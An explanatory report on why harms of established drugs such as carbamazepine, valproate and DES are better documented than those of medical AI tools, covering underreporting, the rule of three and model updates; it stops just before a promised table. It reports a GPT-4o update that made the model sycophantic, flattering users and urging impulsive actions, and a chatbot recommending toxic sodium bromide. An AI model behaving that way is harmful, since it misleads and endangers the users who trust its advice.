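# Why the harms of established medical treatments are better known than those of new AI tools

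## What it means for a treatment's failures to be well known

Doctors learn much of what they know about a treatment's harms after it enters general use. Trials before approval show the common harms. Rarer or slower ones emerge over years, as clinicians describe unusual cases, patients complain or sue, researchers compare treated and untreated people, and regulators rewrite the label. Many AI tools are too new to medicine to have gone through much of this process, and their makers can change them while it is under way. Even so, 81% of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey had adopted AI, according to *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026).

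Carbamazepine shows how much doctors can learn about the harms of an established drug. They have prescribed it since the 1960s for epilepsy and for a facial nerve pain called trigeminal neuralgia. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, publishes the label for one brand, *Carbatrol (carbamazepine) Extended-Release Capsules*. The label opens with a warning about two related skin reactions, Stevens-Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis, which can be fatal. It reports 1 to 6 cases per 10,000 new users in countries with mainly white populations, and about ten times as many in some Asian countries. Over 90% of the patients who have a reaction have it within the first few months of treatment. The label also identifies a variant of the immune gene HLA-B as a risk factor. More than 15% of people in Hong Kong, Thailand and Malaysia carry the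 variant, compared with fewer than 1% in Japan and Korea. According to the label, doctors should test patients whose ancestry makes the variant likely before starting them on the drug.

Researchers learned the facts on that label in different ways. They found the gene by comparing patients who had the reaction with patients who did not, and the genetic warning appears on a *Carbatrol* label that the FDA filed among its safety changes of December 2007, some four decades after the drug came into use. Another comparison of this type showed that carbamazepine multiplies the risk of two blood disorders by five to eight. Those disorders normally affect six and two people per million a year, so even the raised risk is tiny. Analysts found a third harm by pooling 199 placebo-controlled trials of 11 epilepsy drugs. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in 0.43% of treated patients and 0.24% of those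 on placebo, or about one extra case for every 530 people treated. No single doctor would have spotted so small a difference. Nobody yet knows how carbamazepine works, but researchers have still been able to identify these harms.

ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for hospitals, went on sale on 8 January 2026. The launch announcement (OpenAI, 2026) named eight health systems that were already introducing it. It reported that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 outputs from the company's models, and that GPT-5.2, the model underneath the product at launch, had scored higher than earlier models on HealthBench, which grades answers to realistic medical questions against physicians' criteria. It also cited a study with Penda Health, a primary care provider in Kenya, in which an assistant built on an OpenAI model reduced errors of diagnosis and treatment. This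 is evidence of benefit, but the announcement contains nothing like the carbamazepine warning. It gives no rate of harm, no list of the ways the tool goes wrong, and no group of patients at special risk. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare* noted that OpenAI had not said whether it had guardrails against invented sources. Becker's Hospital Review's *AdventHealth deploys ChatGPT for Healthcare* reports that by May a system of more than 50 hospitals was rolling the tool out, and that its physician advisers could use it to summarise patients' charts.

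### Terms

A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a treatment or tool goes wrong, described well enough for someone to recognise it when it recurs. "Carbamazepine causes rashes" is hardly specific enough, but a blistering reaction in the first months of treatment, much more common in carriers of one gene variant, is a failure mode. Some failures of AI tools may already meet this standard. *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, an opinion piece by Ruani, recounts the case of a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt. It suggested sodium bromide, and weeks later he was in hospital with bromide poisoning. When his clinicians asked ChatGPT the same question, it again suggested bromide, with no warning that it is toxic. The case is described well enough for others to recognise the failure, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

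An *adverse event* is any harm that follows the use of a treatment or tool, whether or not the use caused it. Romania's medicines regulator, ANM (2013), takes an equally broad definition from national law. This breadth lets a nurse record an adverse event without first determining its cause. A *signal* is a pattern in reports or data that suggests a new harm and calls for investigation, which in many cases does not confirm the harm. *Minimum requirements for the monitoring of data in the Eudravigilance database*, part of Europe's drug-safety rules, sets the threshold for a signal at a link "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action".

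An *exposure* is one use of a treatment or tool by or on one person, and the number of exposures is the denominator of any harm rate. Ten reports of harm would give a reported rate of one in a hundred after a thousand uses, but one in a million after ten million. For carbamazepine, the label counts new users. Outsiders had no count for ChatGPT for Healthcare at launch because OpenAI did not specify how extensively the named hospitals were using it, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches healthcare product line, signs up major US hospitals* pointed out.

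A *version* of an AI tool is one fixed combination of model, instructions, data sources and safeguards, and an *update* replaces one version with another, with or without notice to users. Besides the model, HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) lists prompts, document retrieval, guardrails and the interface among the things that can alter performance. *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* (Handler, 2025) summarises a report from experts convened by the medical journal JAMA. It contrasts drugs, which stay the same after approval, with a sepsis-prediction algorithm that its makers can update weekly and a generative model that can change daily. Handler also says that a pill behaves the same way no matter who takes it, which goes too far, because carriers of the HLA-B variant can react differently. But carbamazepine was the same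 molecule in 1990 and in 2020, so doctors can combine cases from those years. It is much less clear when they can combine cases from different versions of an AI tool.

### Safe, known, and known to the user

Three claims about a treatment are easy to confuse: that it is safe, that its harms are known, and that the person using it knows them. Carbamazepine is dangerous to some people, and its dangers are well documented. An AI assistant may be safer but have harms that are less well documented. The assistant in the Penda study lowered the overall number of errors, but a tool can do that while adding new errors that nobody has yet described.

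Valproate, another epilepsy drug, shows how long a harm can be known to experts and not to patients. *Failures in reproductive health policy* reports that by the 1980s researchers had confirmed that the drug damages the fetus, with birth defects or impaired development after up to 40% of exposures in pregnancy. In 1973, according to documents described in The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, British regulators told doctors about fetal harm in animals but kept the warning off package inserts so that there would be "no danger of patients themselves seeing it". In a 2017 survey by epilepsy charities, cited in *Valproate use in women aged 15–44 years*, around 70% of the women on valproate had not received the changed advice about pregnancy.

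European regulators introduced a pregnancy prevention programme for valproate in 2018. In *The Awareness and Adherence of the Valproate Pregnancy Prevention Program*, Oliveri, Hansen and colleagues (2023) later surveyed about a hundred each of prescribers, pharmacists and patients in Denmark. They found that 95.0% of prescribers knew of the drug's risk in pregnancy, but only 78.6% of pharmacists and 81.6% of patients did. A chatbot's user is often the patient, with no prescriber or pharmacist in between who might know the tool's risks.

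### From a harm to common knowledge

A harm becomes common knowledge through a chain of eight links. Each can break in its own way.

1. The harm occurs. If too few people have used the treatment, a rare harm may not have happened to anyone yet.
2. Someone notices it. Staff may take it for an ordinary bad outcome, or not regard it as harm at all.
3. Someone attributes it to the treatment. The patient's underlying illness often offers an easier explanation.
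4. Someone reports it. Clinicians are busy, may fear blame, and may not know where to send a report.
5. Someone pools the report with others. Cases stay in separate hospitals and companies, or people describe the same harm in different words.
6. Researchers test whether the treatment is to blame. They may lack a comparison group or a count of exposures, or the product may have changed in the meantime.
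7. A regulator, maker or hospital acts. The evidence may be in dispute, or nobody may have both the power and the motive.
8. Teachers, colleagues and labels pass the lesson on. The warning may stop short of the person who needs it, as it did with valproate.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had captured the harm events that its own reviewers found in patients' records. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals had missed many of them, often because staff used a narrow definition of harm. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, they missed 49% of 299 events in a sample of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, compared with 86% in a 2012 report by the same office. KFF Health News' *Many Hospitals Fail To Identify ‘Harm Events’ For Medicare Patients*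 reports that some hospitals had trouble distinguishing the harm from the patient's underlying condition, and so attributing it to care. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and even fewer led to any improvement.

Harms that should be reported outside the hospital often are not. In a companion memorandum, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the inspector general found that hospitals had reported only five of the 15 captured events that federal or state rules required them to report externally. Underreporting is greater for drugs, where most reporting is voluntary. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, which found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. Even severe reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian count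 of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, one of the most conspicuous drug reactions, over six years. Only 4% of them, or about 27, were reported to the national monitoring programme.

Yet that reaction appears at the top of the carbamazepine label. Reporting can miss nearly all cases and still make a harm known, provided that the product is heavily used and stays the same long enough for the few reports to accumulate. AI tools can be heavily used too, but they may not generate the reports. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a European university hospital that built a language-model assistant into its records system. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians tried it; afterwards, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations over five months. The volume of feedback was lower than in the pilot. Yuksel takes this to mean that routine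 use discourages voluntary reporting, and concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring as well.

### Three kinds of AI tool

Some AI software is legally a medical device. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, and most of the AI tools it has cleared are for medical imaging, such as software that looks for suspicious spots on a mammogram. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that none is generative, meaning able to compose text or images. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, counts one. This is UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025 with a narrow language-model function under clinicians' supervision. The disagreement may be largely about what "generative" means, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a fixed protocol with a conversational interface.

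Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT for Healthcare search the medical literature, summarise charts and draft notes for clinicians. Vaidya and Hughes (2026) report in *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* that clinicians in more than 35 specialties can consult another assistant, a chatbot built on the Mayo Clinic's medical knowledge base. Many clinical decision-support systems are outside the FDA's jurisdiction, and general chatbots that people consult at home about their health, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are currently outside it too.

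| Kind of tool | Who can change it | Who learns of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Software regulated as a medical device | The manufacturer, within limits the regulator sets; also the developer of any outside model beneath it | The regulator, when a change needs its review; the manufacturer, if the model's developer gives notice or the manufacturer's own tests catch the change |
| Language-model assistants for clinicians | The vendor, the model's developer and the hospital | The hospital, as far as its contract provides; clinicians, if the hospital passes the news on |
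| General chatbots | The company that runs them | Users, if the company announces it |

The manufacturer of a regulated device may not control all of it, because many new products are built on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose AI model that supports many products and often belongs to another company. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency counts limited visibility into such models among the risks. According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whoever supplies the model. The FDA asked how manufacturers might detect and respond to the developer's updates to the model, and suggested contracts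 and technical controls. It also raised the possibility of a voluntary, confidential filing in which developers could describe their models and commit to giving notice of updates. The FDA stresses in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that none of this is policy yet.

Hospitals also change their assistants, sometimes without realizing it. ChatGPT for Healthcare can draw on the policies and care pathways in a hospital's own document system, so an administrator who replaces one of those documents creates a new version of the tool. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers, as Yuksel's does, at least decides when to replace the model. It is unsettled who should watch for worsening performance after such changes. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors ought to keep their products working well, but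 "that's not always happening".

### Time, volume and institutions

Some steps in making a failure well known take calendar time. Valproate's effects on a child's development may not show until years after the pregnancy, and studying more pregnancies would not reveal them sooner. Other steps only need enough use. A reaction that affects a few people in 10,000 turns up quickly if enough people take the drug. General chatbots are already used heavily enough for this. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions, according to the company's own figures in OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). A failure that affected one in 10,000 of them would occur about 4,000 times a day, though it might go unnoticed.

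Other links need only institutions: a duty to report, somewhere to send the report, someone with the power to act on it, and a way to reach the user. In 1973, British officials already had a warning to give, and more years or more patients would not have put it on the package insert.

For AI tools, it matters which steps in making failures known need calendar time, which need only a large volume of use, and which need only institutions. A step that takes five years is too slow for a version that lasts five months, but people can build a missing institution.

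## How much use it takes to find a rare harm

A harm that affects one person in 10,000 will probably not appear among the first thousand people who use a treatment. A short calculation gives the number of uses needed before doctors can expect to see a case, and it can be extended to allow for cases that nobody recognises or reports. Neither version helps with harms that take years to develop.

### The rule of three

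Suppose a treatment harms each person who uses it with probability p, independently of everyone else. The chance that one person escapes harm is 1 − p, and the chance that n people all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one case is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a harm that strikes 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 10% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000.

The chance of at least one case reaches 95% when (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and n ≈ 3/p.

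The calculation also works in reverse. If n people have used a treatment and none has come to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one case. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three* and 3/n the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983.

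If nobody in a trial of 1,000 patients has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect up to 3 in 1,000 people. A trial of that size has a 37% chance of missing a reaction whose true rate is 1 in 1,000. If half of the patients took a placebo, only 500 took the drug, and the upper limit doubles to 6 in 1,000.

Surgeons needed the same reminder during the boom in keyhole surgery, when some reported series with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged them to apply the 3/n formula, which holds when n is above 30, before being reassured by such results. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can exclude only rates above about 3%. If the true rate were 1 in 200, about six surgeons in ten would still have cut none after 100 operations.

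The upper limit is easy to misuse as an estimate. A regulator who uses 3 in 1,000 to weigh risks against benefits will probably overstate the harm and may reject a useful drug. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this kind of caution can backfire. It recommends starting from what is already known, such as the record of similar treatments, and considering the whole range of plausible rates. Starting from ignorance doesn't give a single estimate, because statisticians represent ignorance in several ways. After 1,000 exposures and no cases, one standard choice gives an average estimate of about 1 in 1,000 and another gives about 1 in 2,000.

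### What trials before approval leave unfound

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) examined how often important risks come to light only after approval. It followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Of these, 39 were biologics (drugs made from living cells, such as antibodies). The study counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and FDA safety communications (public notices about a risk).

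After approval, 71 of the drugs studied, or 32%, had a total of 123 safety events, such as withdrawals or new warnings. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, and for a quarter of the affected drugs it was six years or more. Only three events were withdrawals. Most of the drugs remained useful, but doctors had been prescribing them for years without a warning that the FDA later thought necessary.

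Psychiatric drugs had nearly four times the rate of safety events after approval that other drugs had. The rate was about double for biologics, for drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline, and for those with accelerated approval, which the agency can grant on early evidence of benefit. But drugs with review times under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, so haste alone doesn't explain the differences.

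The 4.2 years includes the time doctors took to recognise the harm and the FDA took to act, as well as the time it took for enough people to use the drug. Downing told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the analysis could not show whether regulators were finding the right number of problems. He thought they might find problems sooner by linking medical records, insurance claims and patient registries.

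Other counts depend heavily on what the researchers include. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), at a median of 2.2 years. It also counts new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label, which account for most of the difference. Only six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning. An older JAMA study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, put a drug's chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal at 20% over 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings in that study came within seven years.

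Larger trials would find some of these harms earlier, but by the rule of three, a company that wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 reaction would have to treat 30,000 people before approval, and 300,000 for a 1-in-100,000 reaction. Patients who could have benefited from the drug would have to wait. Regulators therefore approve drugs knowing that some rarer harms will first appear in ordinary patients. The same arithmetic applies to AI tools. A hospital that tries one on 1,000 patients and sees no harm has ruled out only rates of harm above 3 in 1,000, and only for the version it tried.

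### Strange harms and familiar ones

The rule of three gives the number of exposures needed for one case to occur. One case is enough only if someone can tell what caused it, which is much easier when the harm is unusual. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT developed bromide poisoning, which hardly anyone gets today, so his doctors had good reason to ask where the bromide had come from. Suppose a chatbot wrongly reassures people with chest pain, and a few of them have heart attacks at home. Each would look like any other heart attack, and the only evidence against the chatbot would be slightly more heart attacks among its users.

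Suppose the chatbot causes one extra heart attack per 10,000 users, and 1 in 100 users would have had one anyway over the same period. By the rule of three, there is a 95% chance of at least one extra case among 30,000 users, and on average there will be three. But there will also be about 300 ordinary heart attacks, and that number typically varies by about 17 (the square root of 300) through chance alone, so nobody could detect the three extra cases.

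With 4 million users, there would be about 40,000 ordinary heart attacks, with a typical variation of 200, and 400 extra ones. That excess is twice the typical variation, which is about the least a statistician would take seriously. So finding the familiar harm takes over 130 times as many exposures as finding a strange one of the same frequency. In general, finding a familiar harm takes about 4b/p² exposures, where b is the background rate of the illness. Halving p doubles the number of exposures needed to find a strange harm but quadruples the number for a familiar one.

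Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the analyst knows the background rate exactly. A 1% error in that rate would create or hide 400 heart attacks among the 4 million users, as many as the chatbot caused. Comparing users with non-users might not help, since the two groups differ. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 44% of US adults under 30 ask chatbots about health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. Users would have fewer heart attacks because they tend to be younger, even if the chatbot were causing some. Analysts can adjust for age but not for differences they haven't measured, and adding more users makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

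### Allowing for cases that nobody reports

For a strange harm, the rule of three needs only a small change to allow for missing reports. If people report a share r of the cases, then reported cases occur at a rate of p × r per exposure. The number of exposures needed for a 95% chance of at least one report is therefore:

n ≈ 3/(p × r)

If a harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 exposures and every case is reported, 30,000 exposures give about a 95% chance of at least one report. But a review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. If only 6% of cases are reported, the same chance requires about 500,000 exposures.

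For a chatbot, the share of harms reported could be far lower. Suppose a tenth of the people it harms realise something has gone wrong, a fifth of those connect it with the chatbot's advice, and one in twenty of those sends a report. Then r is 0.1%, and finding the harm takes 30 million exposures. These shares are illustrative, but they show how three fairly ordinary obstacles can together leave 999 out of 1,000 harms unreported. A chatbot with a million health conversations a day would still reach 30 million in a month.

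| How often the harm occurs | Exposures needed if people report every case | If they report 6% | If they report 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500,000 | 30 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 million | 300 million |
| People harmed by then, on average | 3 | 50 | 3,000 |

The bottom row is the same for every harm in the table. On average, n exposures harm np people, and when n is 3/(p × r), that comes to 3/r, which doesn't depend on how rare the harm is. Heavy use brings the first report sooner, but only better recognition and reporting can reduce the number of people harmed before it arrives. If the makers of the chatbot raised r from 0.1% to 1%, about 300 people would come to harm by that point instead of 3,000.

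A single report may also not persuade anyone to investigate. For a 95% chance of at least three reports, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the number of exposures needed rises from 30 million to 63 million. If nobody recognises the harm, r is zero and no amount of use will produce a report.

### How many people ask chatbots about health

Actual use is far above a million conversations a day. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health in July 2026. The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. At the 40 million people a day that OpenAI reported in January, ChatGPT would pass 30 million exposures in about 18 hours.

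Surveys also find heavy use. In June 2026, 34% of US adults surveyed by Kikuchi and colleagues said they used chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reported in March that 32% had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year.

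These totals overstate how much anyone could learn about a particular failure, because many health conversations carry no risk of it. OpenAI counted nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance alone. The best independent breakdown comes from Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Of these conversations, 10.2% were mainly about health by one count, and 22% were about health by a broader count that includes emotional support. Only a quarter of that 22%, or about one in 18 of all conversations, asked about a symptom or condition.

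A failure may depend on a much narrower topic. ChatGPT's bromide suggestion could only harm someone who asked about replacing salt. Suppose a failure harms 1 in 100 people who ask about a certain topic, and only 1 in 100,000 health conversations touches on that topic. The harm rate across all health conversations is then 1 in 10 million. If people report 0.1% of cases, it takes 30 billion conversations to be 95% sure of at least one report, or about two years at 40 million a day. OpenAI releases new models much faster than that, and went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 in the first half of 2026 alone. Testers who already suspect the failure can find it much sooner by asking the model a few hundred questions about that topic.

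The formula also assumes that exposures are independent, and conversations with the same person are not. The Rutgers University figures cover 65,689 adults, and about half of the people in the study had at least one conversation that touched on health. That makes roughly 350,000 conversations mainly about health, from some 32,000 people. If a researcher read them all and found no case of some harm, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about 1 in 115,000 conversations. But some harms may depend on the person, as carbamazepine's skin reaction depends on a gene. For those, the researcher has only 32,000 independent exposures and can exclude only harms that affect more than about 1 person in 10,000.

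The person at risk is often not the user. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about healthcare for someone else, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). A child or an elderly parent who is harmed may not know that a chatbot played a part, which lowers r further.

### Harms that need calendar time

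Some harms, like valproate's effects on a child's development, take years to appear no matter how many people are exposed. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen developed in 1938, is a well-documented example. Doctors soon began prescribing it to prevent miscarriage and other complications of pregnancy. *History of Medicine* (2015), an article in the AMA Journal of Ethics, gives an estimate of 2 to 4 million pregnant women treated in the United States.

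In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston saw eight patients aged 15 to 22 with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer that was very rare even in older women. "None of us had heard of it in young people," Arthur Herbst, who led the study of the cases, recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*. The researchers compared the patients' histories with those of other young women and found that the mothers of seven of the eight patients had taken DES during pregnancy. They published the result in April 1971, some three decades after doctors began prescribing the drug. DES came off the US market that year, but doctors in some other countries prescribed it into the 1980s, according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*.

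The same article puts the risk at about 1 in 750 exposed daughters. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of at least one case requires about 2,250 daughters, or about 4,500 pregnancies, since about half of babies are boys. If doctors had spread their 2 to 4 million prescriptions evenly over the years from 1938 to 1971, they would have treated that many women every two to four weeks. The drug therefore had enough users almost from the start, but the daughters needed time to grow up. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) reports that doctors diagnosed most cases between the ages of 14 and 22, so the first daughters' cancers could hardly have revealed the danger before the early 1950s. A review of 420 cases found a small second peak at age 42.

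When the cancers appeared, eight cases were enough for the Boston doctors to notice the harm, because the disease was so unusual in young women. DES also slightly raises the daughters' risk of breast cancer, according to *Cancer of the vagina*, but the doctors could not have detected that from eight cases because breast cancer is much more common.

*Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011) notes that four clinical trials in the early 1950s had already found no evidence that DES worked. Its use then declined, but many doctors are thought to have kept prescribing it through the 1960s. Testing whether the drug prevented miscarriage took only the length of a pregnancy, and a drug with no benefit isn't worth even an unknown risk. If doctors had acted on those trials, they would have spared many of the daughters without knowing about the cancer.

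AI tools could have slow harms too. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a melanoma is a harmless mole, they may not find out for months or years. Clinicians who rely on software to read scans could gradually lose the skill to read them unaided, and people who consult a chatbot about every worry could come to depend on it. Studying a million people who each use a chatbot for one day would not show what a year of daily use does to a person.

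Researchers can sometimes shorten the wait by looking for an early sign of harm. A hospital could test its radiologists without the software every few months, and might notice their skill declining well before missed tumours harmed patients. But if the decline takes a year to develop, no test in the first month will find it, however many radiologists take part.

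## What a model update does to the evidence already gathered

The rule of three assumes that every exposure is to the same treatment, which is close to true for most drugs. But an AI tool can go through several versions in a year, and each time doctors have to decide how much of the record from the old versions still applies.

### What can change, and who hears of it

A drug's molecule stays the same, but manufacturers can change the rest of the tablet or capsule, and occasionally this alters the drug's effect. In 1968, patients in Brisbane began to show signs of poisoning on their usual doses of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug. The manufacturer had replaced the filler in the capsules with lactose, and patients were absorbing more of the drug.

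An AI tool has more parts, and more people can change them. The developer can retrain the model, which alters its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The developer, the vendor or the hospital can edit the hidden instructions the model receives before each conversation. Any of them can also replace the documents the tool searches, or the software that searches them. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies changes to the search software alone, and counts the queries that the old software could support but the new software can't. Vendors also add or relax safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers.

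Some products route each question to one of several models. ChatGPT began doing this in August 2025, when GPT-5 launched with a router that sent questions to either a fast model or one that reasons for longer. Two people who asked the same question on the same day could therefore get answers from different models.

A hospital may not be told when a model it uses is changed or retired. Microsoft, which rents out OpenAI's models among others, sends retirement notices to whoever owns the subscription. If that is a software company, the hospital depends on the company to pass them on. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, point out that some vendors do not disclose a precise version identifier. Clinicians see only what goes into the model and what comes out, and *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box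 Large Language Models in Healthcare* warns that this is not enough to detect unannounced version changes reliably.

A model's performance can also drift without any update. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* gives the example of a laboratory that changes its analysers or its reference intervals (the ranges it treats as normal), so the model receives different data.

### How far an update can shift behaviour

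The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly all 1,000 composite, so it did about as well as random guessing. It had stopped working through the problem step by step, although the prompt asked it to. The older GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

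GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. To produce that 4.2-point drop, at least 4.2% of the answers must have gone from right to wrong, and as many as 8.2% could have if another 4.0% went from wrong to right. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by just 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed, so up to 14% could have gone from right to wrong. Some of these changes are due to chance. When Chen and colleagues ran a single version of GPT-3.5 twice on a different task, an opinion survey, its answers differed on 3% to 7% of the questions.

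Some of the apparent losses had little to do with ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the marks removed, the share that worked rose from 52% to 70%. Hospital software that expects a model's answer in a fixed format could break in the same way after an update that improved the model.

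Updates to more recent models also break answers that used to be right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied small models that anyone can download. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 121 to 296, and each update broke 17 to 40 of those. The broken answers were not simply the ones with the lowest confidence in the old version.

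How much harm an update does also depends on the instructions given to the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether a document answers a search query. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini produced a regression rate of 28.0% with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another. Two hospitals using the same model with different hidden instructions could therefore see quite different effects from the same update.

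### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

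The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. People tend to like flattery, so their approval was a poor test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

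OpenAI found the problem in about three days. For new drugs that had a safety event, the FDA took a median of 4.2 years to reach the first one. But this failure showed up in ordinary conversations, where many people could see it. If the update had produced dangerous advice for one user in 100,000, the problem would probably have lasted much longer.

According to *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, the sycophantic version also never reached the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. So for a few days "GPT-4o" referred to at least two versions, and people could not use complaints about one to judge the other.

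### Are newer versions safer on medical questions?

Exam scores have mostly improved. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested "GPT-4" on 191 practice questions for the UK licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024. Its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with multiple-choice options and from 68.1% to 81.7% without them. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for the gain without options, which would make it indistinguishable from chance. That must be a mistake, because a net gain of 26 answers out of 191 gives a p-value of about 0.01 at most on the statistical test they used.

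The researchers could not say what had improved, because OpenAI had updated the model under the same name without disclosing the changes. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) raises the same problem with a review of mental-health studies, which pooled results for "GPT-4" although that name had covered several versions with materially different behaviour.

Newer models also do better on some tests of unsafe behaviour. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 45 downloadable models and found fewer safety violations among the larger and more recent ones. Extra training on medical text, which also produces a new version of a model, reduced violations in only 7 of 14 cases. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tested models on 211 mistakes that medical experts had confirmed. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and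 GPT-5.2 did best, with at least 39% correct, while GPT-4o got at most 15%. These results suggest that the updates fixed some failures and left many others, but they can't show how often a model errs in general, because the test included only known mistakes.

Results from real conversations are less favourable. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 people in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another company's model, then rated the safety of the replies. The table shows the share of health conversations that it rated high-risk for each model that answered.

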